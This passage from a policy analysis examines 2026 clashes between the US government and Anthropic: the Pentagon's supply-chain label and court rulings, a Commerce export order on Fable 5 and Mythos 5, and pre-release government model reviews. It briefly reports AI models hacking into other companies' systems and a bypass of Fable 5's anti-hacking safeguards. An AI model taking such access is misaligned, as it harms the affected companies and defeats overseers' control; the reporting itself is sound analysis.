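In the other case, the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the appeal. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military procurement during an active conflict. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas held in a September opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. Its definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He also had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law, so the two rulings are compatible on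 that point.

They do conflict on free speech. Katsas found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI. The timing fits this, since Hegseth tied his threat to the contract clause on 24 February, two days before Amodei publicly refused. But the Pentagon's risk assessment listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown, which is hard to explain if Anthropic's public statements played no part.

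On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the petition argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Anthropic remained excluded from Pentagon work in the meantime.

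### Can a supplier's control over its model be a security risk?

The government's case rests on a lab's ability to change its product in ways a customer can't easily detect. Michael warned in a four-page risk assessment that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny notes press reports that the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, and that the contractor was Palantir, a data-analysis company. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic did not object to that use.

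A model on the Pentagon's classified systems is a fixed copy that Anthropic can't reach, change or switch off. Within weeks, the government shifted from Michael's first warning to the risk that Anthropic might build unwanted behaviour into the next version. Katsas accepted this argument. The Pentagon has to keep updating, he wrote, because it can't use AI systems "trapped in amber", and Anthropic shapes each version through training. At the May hearing, Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

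Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, makes a related argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. Thayer contends that if a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses, commanders cannot be sure that a system they depend on will do what they need.

This concern is serious because nobody can fully inspect what training has put into a model, and a company that objects to a use on principle might well train its next model to refuse it.

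It is much weaker as a reason to single out Anthropic. The Pentagon and its contractors test every new Claude model before using it, and the government's lawyers conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model. Models from OpenAI or Google could hide the same defects. The remaining claim was that the Pentagon couldn't trust Anthropic in particular. But if the danger was that Anthropic would secretly alter its models whatever the contract said, accepting the clause would not have removed that danger. Lin read the government's position as an admission that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment by agreeing on 27 February.

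Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in her D.C. Circuit dissent that the 2018 law lists "manipulate" alongside words like "sabotage", so it should cover only deceptive acts. She warned that, under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label. A bipartisan group of 17 former officials later told the court that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*).

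### What Anthropic lost

The contract itself brought Anthropic at most $100 million a year, about 0.2% of its annualised revenue of more than $47 billion in May 2026. The company was also growing fast, so the threat of losing the contract was weak.

Hegseth's boycott was far more dangerous. Taken literally, it barred Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX from dealing with Anthropic, because all four sell to the military, and they are also Anthropic's largest suppliers of computing power. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the ban, and one partner moved a project for the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model. If the measures stood, Anthropic expected to lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and billions of dollars of its 2026 revenue.

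Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May and were discussing a valuation of about $2 trillion by October. The government's lawyers cited the increase as evidence that the ban had done no harm. Judge Lin replied that the increase reflected her injunction, which had restored the conditions that existed before the ban.

She is right about the boycott, which lasted less than a month. But the designation under the 2018 law stayed in force throughout, and Anthropic still reached these valuations. Being excluded only from Pentagon work therefore seems to have done it little harm. After Lin's first ruling, Anthropic could also keep working for other federal agencies, as MeriTalk pointed out in April.

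This suggests that a state gets little leverage over a lab just by being a large customer, at least when the lab has many other customers. It has more leverage when it can get those customers and the lab's suppliers to stop doing business with the lab. The courts blocked that in Anthropic's case, so nobody knows whether the company would have held out against a year-long boycott.

### What the Pentagon lost

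OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. In the bargaining model, a joint refusal by several labs is fragile, and here the labs never attempted one. Other leading companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work before the deadline, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work too. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but only in a personal capacity, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

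Replacing Claude still took much longer than signing a contract with another supplier. In early March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Claude's removal within 180 days, by early September. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported in June that the military was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems. On 31 August, ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). On 11 September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the move was nearly complete. The military thus kept using Claude for more than six months after Hegseth called Anthropic a threat to national security.

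Customers on Vercel's gateway often drop a model within weeks. The Pentagon was slower to drop Anthropic's, probably because officials must approve a model before it goes onto classified systems, however capable it is. This gives an established supplier some leverage until a replacement is approved. Trump seemed aware of that leverage, since he threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during the phase-out. Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help with the transition, and it couldn't have switched off the copies already in use.

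The loss in quality was probably small for most military work, since OpenAI's and Google's best models were close behind Anthropic's.

Some officials still wanted Anthropic's technology. In April 2026, less than six weeks after the ban, the company announced that it would supply its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work. Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on it, and according to news reports Lin cited, NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Defense Department, began using it. Lin saw this as evidence that the government didn't really believe Anthropic would sabotage its models. It also fits the idea that a state's resolve weakens when a lab has something its rivals can't match. But Lin's injunction had just lifted the wider ban, and the White House and the NSA may have cared less about the contract dispute than Hegseth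 did.

The ban may also have damaged the Pentagon's relations with its other suppliers. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin that it had led to cancelled contracts and frozen partnerships, and that their members feared similar treatment. Some companies may now avoid military work or charge more for it, while others may become more compliant, which Hegseth might count as a gain. Lin concluded that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic.

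### If there had been only one lab

The dispute broadly supports the prediction that a government will hold out longer against a lab with close rivals. In November, nearly nine months after the ban, the Pentagon was still excluding Anthropic and had several other suppliers that accepted its terms.

If Claude had been the only model at the frontier, Hegseth could not have told Amodei about other vendors. The Pentagon would have had three main options: accept the two limits, make do with a weaker model, or force Anthropic to supply the best one. It had accepted the limits for about two years and began to insist on removing them as more labs became willing to sell to the military, although Hegseth's politics may explain the change just as well as the competition.

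If Anthropic had been the only supplier, the Defense Production Act would have been a more believable threat than a ban, because the Pentagon would have needed the product. An order under the Act would have been most useful for getting the existing model on new terms, the demand Rozenshtein considers easier to defend. But that model would have lost its lead within months, and some of Anthropic's researchers might have resigned rather than train the next one for uses the company had refused. Pressure to take control of the company would probably have grown then.

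A single lab would also have had much more influence over how the military uses AI. Anthropic's refusal didn't keep AI out of autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, because the Pentagon could buy from labs that set fewer conditions. If no other lab had had a comparable model, Anthropic's usage policy might have limited what the armed forces could do with the best AI, although nobody had elected the company to decide that. Rozenshtein argues that Congress should set the rules for military AI, and that Anthropic would probably have been far more comfortable selling to the Pentagon if Congress had done so.

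## The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models

While the Pentagon dispute was still before the courts, the Commerce Department used export law against Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic switched them off for every customer within five hours of receiving the order, and Commerce withdrew it 18 days later.

### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but Fable 5, the public version, had much stronger safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's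 Fable* (2026).

Researchers at Amazon then reported a way around some of the safeguards meant to stop people using Fable 5 for hacking. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a White House call about another subject, and officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy added that other labs' models worried him too. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic.

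| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Jassy speaks to Bessent |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models, according to a company source |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Lutnick's letter arrives |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| 16 June | Talks in Washington reach an impasse |
| 23 June | A customer sues the government |
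| 26 June | Lutnick lets more than 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Lutnick withdraws the order |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff, and Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time. When Amodei called Lutnick that night about having to take the models offline, Lutnick said that was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). If so, Lutnick used an export law to take the models off the American market as well.

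### A private letter on two legal grounds

Lutnick's order was an "is-informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce office that runs export controls, can use such a letter to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation normally needed for a new rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has regularly used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. But the letter to Anthropic covered all foreign nationals worldwide.

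The procedure helps explain the speed. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the bureau did not need the State, Defense and Energy departments to sign off on the letter, although they review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). The letter had no expiry date and would stay in force until BIS sent another one. Anthropic risked criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed.

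Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Commerce had never used that power, according to an export-control expert in the Reuters report *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, carried by the Miami Herald. The second was a rule that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

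That second ground fits the order badly because the rule concerns a short list of countries, while the order also covered Canadians and Germans. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but found no precedent for imposing a worldwide licence requirement on that basis.

### Is using a model the same as exporting it?

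In three advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had told companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export, provided that no technology or source code was transferred. Companies relied on these opinions, which were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. Fable 5's users never receive its weights or code, so by the bureau's reasoning their access was not an export.

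The House of Representatives had also passed a bill in January, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS power over foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The bill is some evidence that BIS did not already have that power, though legislators sometimes pass a law simply to settle a doubt.

Commerce might reply that giving foreign labs access to a model amounts to handing over the technology, because they can use distillation to turn enough of its answers into a model of their own. Harvard Law Review answers by comparing distillation to reconstructing source code, which programmers write, from object code, the machine-readable version. An engineer can do this with a lot of work, yet the export rules do not treat giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Distillation seems no stronger a reason to treat model access as one.

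Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, offers Commerce a better argument. Some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build or use equipment for cyberattacks. That would support blocking those answers. To justify blocking all foreign use, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably catch them, so the legal question depends partly on how good the safeguards were.

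Rozenshtein thought the legal framework was at least plausible, and stronger than the Pentagon's case for calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

### The customer who sued

Legion LegalTech, an American start-up that makes litigation software and has employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June in federal court in Washington. It had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called integral to building and running its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). That is a strong claim, because the model had been on sale for less than four days. Legion argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, and that Fable 5 and its answers were informational material, which American sanctions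 law shields from control. It asked the judge to set the order aside and signalled that it would also seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported.

Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, so the judge had no order to suspend. No court appears to have ruled on whether Commerce had the power to issue it.

Courts give little protection against a short order. In the Pentagon dispute, Judge Lin suspended Hegseth's measures 17 days after Anthropic sued. If Anthropic had sued Commerce on the Monday after the letter and the case had moved just as quickly, the judge would have ruled on 2 July, the day after Fable 5 came back. Commerce can therefore use the same legal theory again without having defended it in court.

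### What each side says happened

Lutnick wrote that the models might reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the Trump administration, gave a fuller account on social media. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the flaw, that officials had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that they had reluctantly turned to export controls when he refused. An official told Axios that the government had spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model.

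Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It said the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw. In its view, the software weaknesses Fable 5 had identified were minor and already known, and other public models could find them. A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had ever refused to fix anything, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

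Outside specialists mostly sided with Anthropic on how serious the flaw was. An open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions drew over 80 signatures from people in the security industry, including senior figures at Nvidia and Adobe, according to the Miami Herald. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta and had read Amazon's findings, thought the reaction was out of proportion to them. Anthropic later tested weaker models and found that several, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese lab Moonshot, could do everything the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do. If that is right, the order did not deny Chinese military intelligence any capability it would have gained from the reported flaw.

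The government may have been worried about more than this flaw. An administration official told Axios that models below the level of Mythos were not a national security threat, but that any model at or above it would have to go through the administration. From that point of view, Fable 5's safeguards were the only thing keeping Mythos's abilities from the public, so even a small flaw in them was alarming.

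Officials had also lost some trust in Anthropic before the launch. They had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic quickly cut it off when asked, a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan. They also cite a *Washington Post* report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

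Kessler told the House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, which has not been published. Less than a day passed between Amazon's calls and the letter, so any evaluation of the flaw itself must have been very quick. The NSA's earlier lobbying makes it more plausible that officials had largely made up their minds about the risk before Jassy called, and that his report gave them an occasion to act.

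Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon may have made officials less patient. Sacks denied any connection, but Hegseth celebrated the order on social media.

### What the government gained

Anthropic kept Fable 5 on sale after officials asked it to withdraw the model voluntarily. When the binding order came, it complied the same evening. An is-informed letter gives a government much more power to take a product off the market at once than a purchasing contract or a lawsuit does.

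The concessions came later. Anthropic trained a new safety filter that blocks the reported bypass more than 99% of the time. The filter also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding, which users pay for in inconvenience. The company promised to:

- give government testers early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, something an executive order of 2 June had invited labs to do voluntarily;
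- tell officials promptly about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse;
- let them see its reports on threats before publication;
- set up teams to work on government priorities, and provide a "significant" amount of computing power for government testing and research.

Anthropic probably gave up little by making these promises. It had already been giving the government models to test before release for nearly two years, and it presented the commitments partly as a continuation of that work. It also had reason to want some of them, since a common standard for judging bypasses would make another sudden order less likely.

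Anthropic's published commitments do not cover the issues in its dispute with the Pentagon. The company kept its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon did not withdraw its supply-chain designation. The Trump administration had Anthropic's best product switched off for 18 days, but it either did not try to use this to settle the Pentagon dispute or tried and failed.

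The order probably had more effect on other labs. Kessler told the committee that the bureau has "tools at our disposal" against labs that stay out of the testing programme, and that the labs now know this. By then, OpenAI had limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Although the order had drawbacks for the government in June, it may therefore have made labs more likely to accept later requests, as in the bargaining model when one side deals with many firms.

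### Why Lutnick lifted it after 18 days

The government and Anthropic both give improved safeguards as the reason for lifting the export controls. On 30 June, Lutnick wrote that he was withdrawing the controls in light of the bureau's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He also posted that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A US official told Axios that CAISI, the government's AI testing body, and the NSA had rejected Anthropic's first changes. Anthropic made further fixes, and the agency heads approved them one after another. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were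 extraordinarily strong.

Both sides stood to gain from this explanation. Lutnick could show that his order had made the model safer, and Anthropic could sell a product the government had approved.

Other pressures were building at the same time. No official has publicly named them as reasons for the reversal, so their influence is inferred.

Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June that the government wanted the ban to end quickly because a long one could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, told Axios that the order had made the administration's programme for exporting American AI irrelevant (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026).

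*Customers and Congress.* Legion filed a lawsuit, and the specialists wrote an open letter. House members also wrote to Lutnick on 18 June, questioning what the new use of export law would mean for other AI companies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

*Allies.* Foreign governments and companies had also lost access, and leaders raised the issue with Trump at the G7 summit in mid-June.

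*Anthropic's sale of shares.* Bove (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic needed a settlement because investors would be wary of a business that the government could switch off. This gave Anthropic a reason to make concessions, but Lutnick no obvious reason to accept them.

The direct loss of revenue was probably small. Fable 5 accounted for about a fifth of spending on Anthropic's models through Vercel's gateway in July. In May, the company's revenue was running at about $47 billion a year. If Fable 5's share had been the same across all Anthropic's customers, and none had switched to an older Claude model, 18 days without it would have cost Anthropic about $470 million, or 1% of a year's revenue. The true figure must be lower, because the older models stayed online.

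The possibility of another order was a bigger worry for investors. The forecasting company FutureSearch estimated what Anthropic would be worth after a share sale. Its middle forecast stayed near $1.1 trillion after the ban, but its pessimistic one fell to about $627 billion and recovered to only about $720 billion after the reversal. These are one forecaster's estimates, but Anthropic has since also warned in its prospectus that government action could reduce its revenue, disrupt its business and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

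The partial reversal of 26 June is harder to attribute to the new filter. Anthropic built that filter for Fable 5, but Lutnick first released Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that the recipients included major companies and government agencies, some of which run critical infrastructure and use Mythos 5 to defend their systems. Lutnick apparently trusted these organisations and thought keeping the model from them did more harm than good. His letter also exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's, who might otherwise have been barred from working on the fixes.

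### Did the premium make the threat less credible?

In the bargaining model, a government becomes less willing to switch off an AI model as the frontier premium grows, because its own economy loses more. The June order is a weak test of this, since few customers depended on Fable 5 after four days. Under the bargaining model, a government facing so small a premium could keep the order in place for months, but Lutnick lifted it in 18 days.

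The technical explanation fits the dates better. CAISI and the NSA rejected one set of changes, Anthropic made more, and the order ended once the agencies approved them. But this doesn't explain why officials relaxed their demands. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, they at first insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many specialists and Anthropic think is impossible for any current model. The government eventually accepted safeguards that someone will probably find another way around. Either testing had convinced officials that the danger was smaller than they feared, or they had decided that waiting for perfect safeguards would do too much harm. The agencies' test results might show which, but they are not public.

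The evidence fits the bargaining model better where the premium was high. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the organisations that defend critical systems had no equal substitute. Lutnick made his first exception for them after two weeks. Domestic users also got access before foreign ones, which is consistent with the prediction that restrictions on foreigners last longer. On 2 July, after Lutnick had formally withdrawn the order, Anthropic was still working with the government on access for its international partners, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

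The cost to the U.S. economy did not deter Lutnick from sending the letter. At most, it affected how long the order lasted and whom he exempted first. A repeat in late 2026 would be a better test of whether that cost is a deterrent, because customers have had months to build their work around Fable 5 and its successor.

Anthropic's inability to tell foreign users from American ones may have helped the company, because it turned a ban on foreign use into a shutdown at home and gave American companies such as Legion a reason to fight the order. In the earlier example, a ban on foreign sales alone cost the home country a third as much as a full shutdown. A lab that learns to check its users' nationality could keep its American revenue during the next dispute, but it would also make the next order easier for Washington to impose and keep in place.

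## Government review of new models before release

Ten days before Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order inviting labs to show the government their strongest models before launch. These reviews became regular practice over the next six months, although no law requires labs to take part.

### The order of 2 June 2026

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) applies to "covered frontier models". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, based only on classified tests of their cyber abilities. A model that was outstanding at law but poor at hacking would fall outside the order.

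A lab can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the lab can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order sets no limit on how long the partners can have the model before the public does.

The review is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence or clearance for new models. An early draft would have made the review compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. An earlier version set a 90-day window, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). An article in Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have imposed a permit system, because the order invokes no statute that would allow one.

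In May, NIST (2026), which houses CAISI, said that labs were already giving CAISI models, often with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers could see what the models could do. The June order added the NSA's classified threshold and gave officials a role in choosing who else gets early access.

### OpenAI holds back GPT-5.6

In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time Washington had asked an American lab to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that the offices made the request because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

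OpenAI opened a preview of GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that it had told the government which companies were taking part, and that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that officials would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. By Altman's account, officials could veto a customer, whereas the public statement could mean only that OpenAI sent them a list.

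*OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday* (The Decoder) reported that CAISI had run more tests and the Commerce Department had approved a wide launch. OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

### Who chooses the first users?

Until that summer, labs picked their own early users, Anthropic through Project Glasswing and OpenAI through a similar programme called Daybreak. On 17 July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that officials now decided which organisations got early access. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and told CNBC that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

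The denial is accurate about the June order but poorly describes the previous five weeks. Lutnick had written publicly about approving Fable 5, and OpenAI had waited for Commerce before its wide launch.

The same week, the administration launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the June order had called for. The Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security's cyber agency work with companies to collect reports of flaws, check them and decide which to fix first. A single anonymous source told CNBC that Gold Eagle would also put the White House in charge of deciding which companies could use new models. The White House's launch announcement (2026) mentions no such role, but the claim is plausible because the June order had already given officials a part in choosing early users.

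### An unpublished framework

On 4 August, officials showed the labs a framework for carrying out the order but did not publish it. *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Open-weight models are exempt. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, and even the lab's own employees have limited access to it. Officials reportedly want to review models that are nearly ready for launch (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*).

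A month later, labs still had no firm definition of a covered model. One source told Axios that the government's approach amounted to "you know what I mean" (*Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, 2026). The framework was still secret in October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked whether it stops labs from sharing models with foreign governments. This matters to Britain because Washington has asked labs to hold models back from the British AI Security Institute.

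### The Accord and its deadlines

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "Super Intelligence" being the administration's name for AI. The companies made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

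The June order mainly addresses what hackers could do with a model, while the Accord's controls address what a model might do without being asked. In July, OpenAI had confirmed that its models hacked into another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic later disclosed three similar incidents (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The White House said in a statement that the new controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways" (quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post).

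The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the government's AI task force and agreed to these:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a timetable for building technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt basic internal standards that the controls must meet |
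| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent directors to check that it is keeping its promises |

The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A company could meet the deadline for hiring auditors by signing a contract on 31 December. The White House is considering whether to make the Accord binding (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). One of the task force's vice chairs is Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator in its dispute with Anthropic.

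### Why labs agree

The most obvious reason for OpenAI to agree to a limited preview is the order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, points out that Washington can also order labs to do what they offer to do voluntarily. OpenAI got its request less than two weeks after Anthropic's shutdown. Altman told staff that a limited preview was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible, according to The Information. The preview lasted 13 days with 20 customers, which was better than the 18 days Fable 5 spent with none. But a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with officials on the launch since before the shutdown, so fear of a similar order can't be the whole explanation.

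Public contracts give labs another reason to grant the government early access, which RUSI argues can help them win federal work. Axios reported in June that the General Services Administration, which buys for many federal agencies, is also considering privacy and security standards for AI contractors. Still, Anthropic lost its Pentagon work and kept growing, so contracts alone probably would not persuade a lab to delay its main product.

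No public evidence links permits for data centres or power plants to a model's release, so the permits are at most a background concern.

Liability may matter more. In the June order, Trump told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI agents to break into computers. A lab whose own agents have done that has reason to stay on good terms with the administration, although prosecutors would normally have to prove intent. In a civil suit, a lab could also cite government testing as evidence that it had been careful. But the order gives it no immunity, and a court might give little weight to tests whose criteria are secret.

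### What labs gain

OpenAI said it wanted "a repeatable process for future model releases". Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target" (*AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026). So far the labs have gained little predictability, because even the companies that have seen the framework don't know exactly which models it covers.

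The companies included in the discussions may have gained more protection from competitors. Only a handful attended when officials discussed the framework, according to Nolan's source, and smaller labs fear that customers will come to prefer "government-approved" closed models. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reports that open-source developers were largely missing from the preview. But the exemption for open-weight models spares their makers a month's wait. Which effect is larger probably depends on the customer. A bank might pay extra for a model that officials had tested, while a start-up choosing the cheapest model on Vercel's gateway probably wouldn't.

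Critics on the left and the right say the review is effectively a licensing requirement. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, calls it voluntary "in name only", and Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute described it to Nolan as a "de facto licensing regime".

### Is delay a form of leverage?

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that if the White House controls a lab's access to revenue, it can extract concessions from the lab. How much it can extract depends on how much the delay costs the lab.

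On 17 July, the Chinese lab Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, a cheaper open-weight model that, according to CNBC, had largely caught up with GPT-5.6. If OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June instead of previewing it first, the model would have had 21 days on the open market before Kimi K3 appeared. Because of the preview, GPT-5.6 had eight. A full 30-day review starting on 26 June would have ended nine days after Kimi K3 came out.

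That lead was unusually short. Mozilla estimated in September that open models were about four months behind closed ones. Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, said in January that China was about six months behind (Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026).

| Length of the lead | Share lost to a 13-day delay | Share lost to a 30-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| 21 days (GPT-5.6 over Kimi K3) | 62% | all of it |
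| Four months (Mozilla) | 11% | 25% |
| Six months (Hassabis) | 7% | 16% |

The lost revenue is much smaller. A 30-day delay would cost at most 1.6% of a year's revenue, or about $770 million, based on the estimate that Anthropic's 18-day shutdown cost no more than 1%. The loss could be higher if customers moved to a competitor and stayed. Labs can do some of their own testing during the wait, though less if they have to hand over a finished model.

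The restriction on employees could hurt labs more than the delayed release, because labs that use their best model to speed up their own research would also lose that help for a month. An export order normally restricts a lab's internal use only by foreign staff, so the voluntary framework is stricter than the compulsory order on this point.

Delaying a model's release harms the country much less than banning the model. In the earlier bargaining example, the country lost 120 from a year-long shutdown, more than the 50 the government stood to gain. If the government instead held the same model back for 30 days, the country would lose about 10 and the lab about 6.6. If officials value an extra month of testing at more than 10, the lab should believe their threat to delay. Customers like Legion would also have a weak legal case against a delay, because nobody has built a business on an unreleased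 model.

Officials gain leverage from being able to clear one lab in a week and keep another waiting for a month. A fixed 30-day wait for every American lab would leave their ranking roughly unchanged and give officials little to bargain with. The order allows "up to 30 days" and the criteria are secret, so a lab that waited longer than its rival would find it hard to prove unfair treatment.

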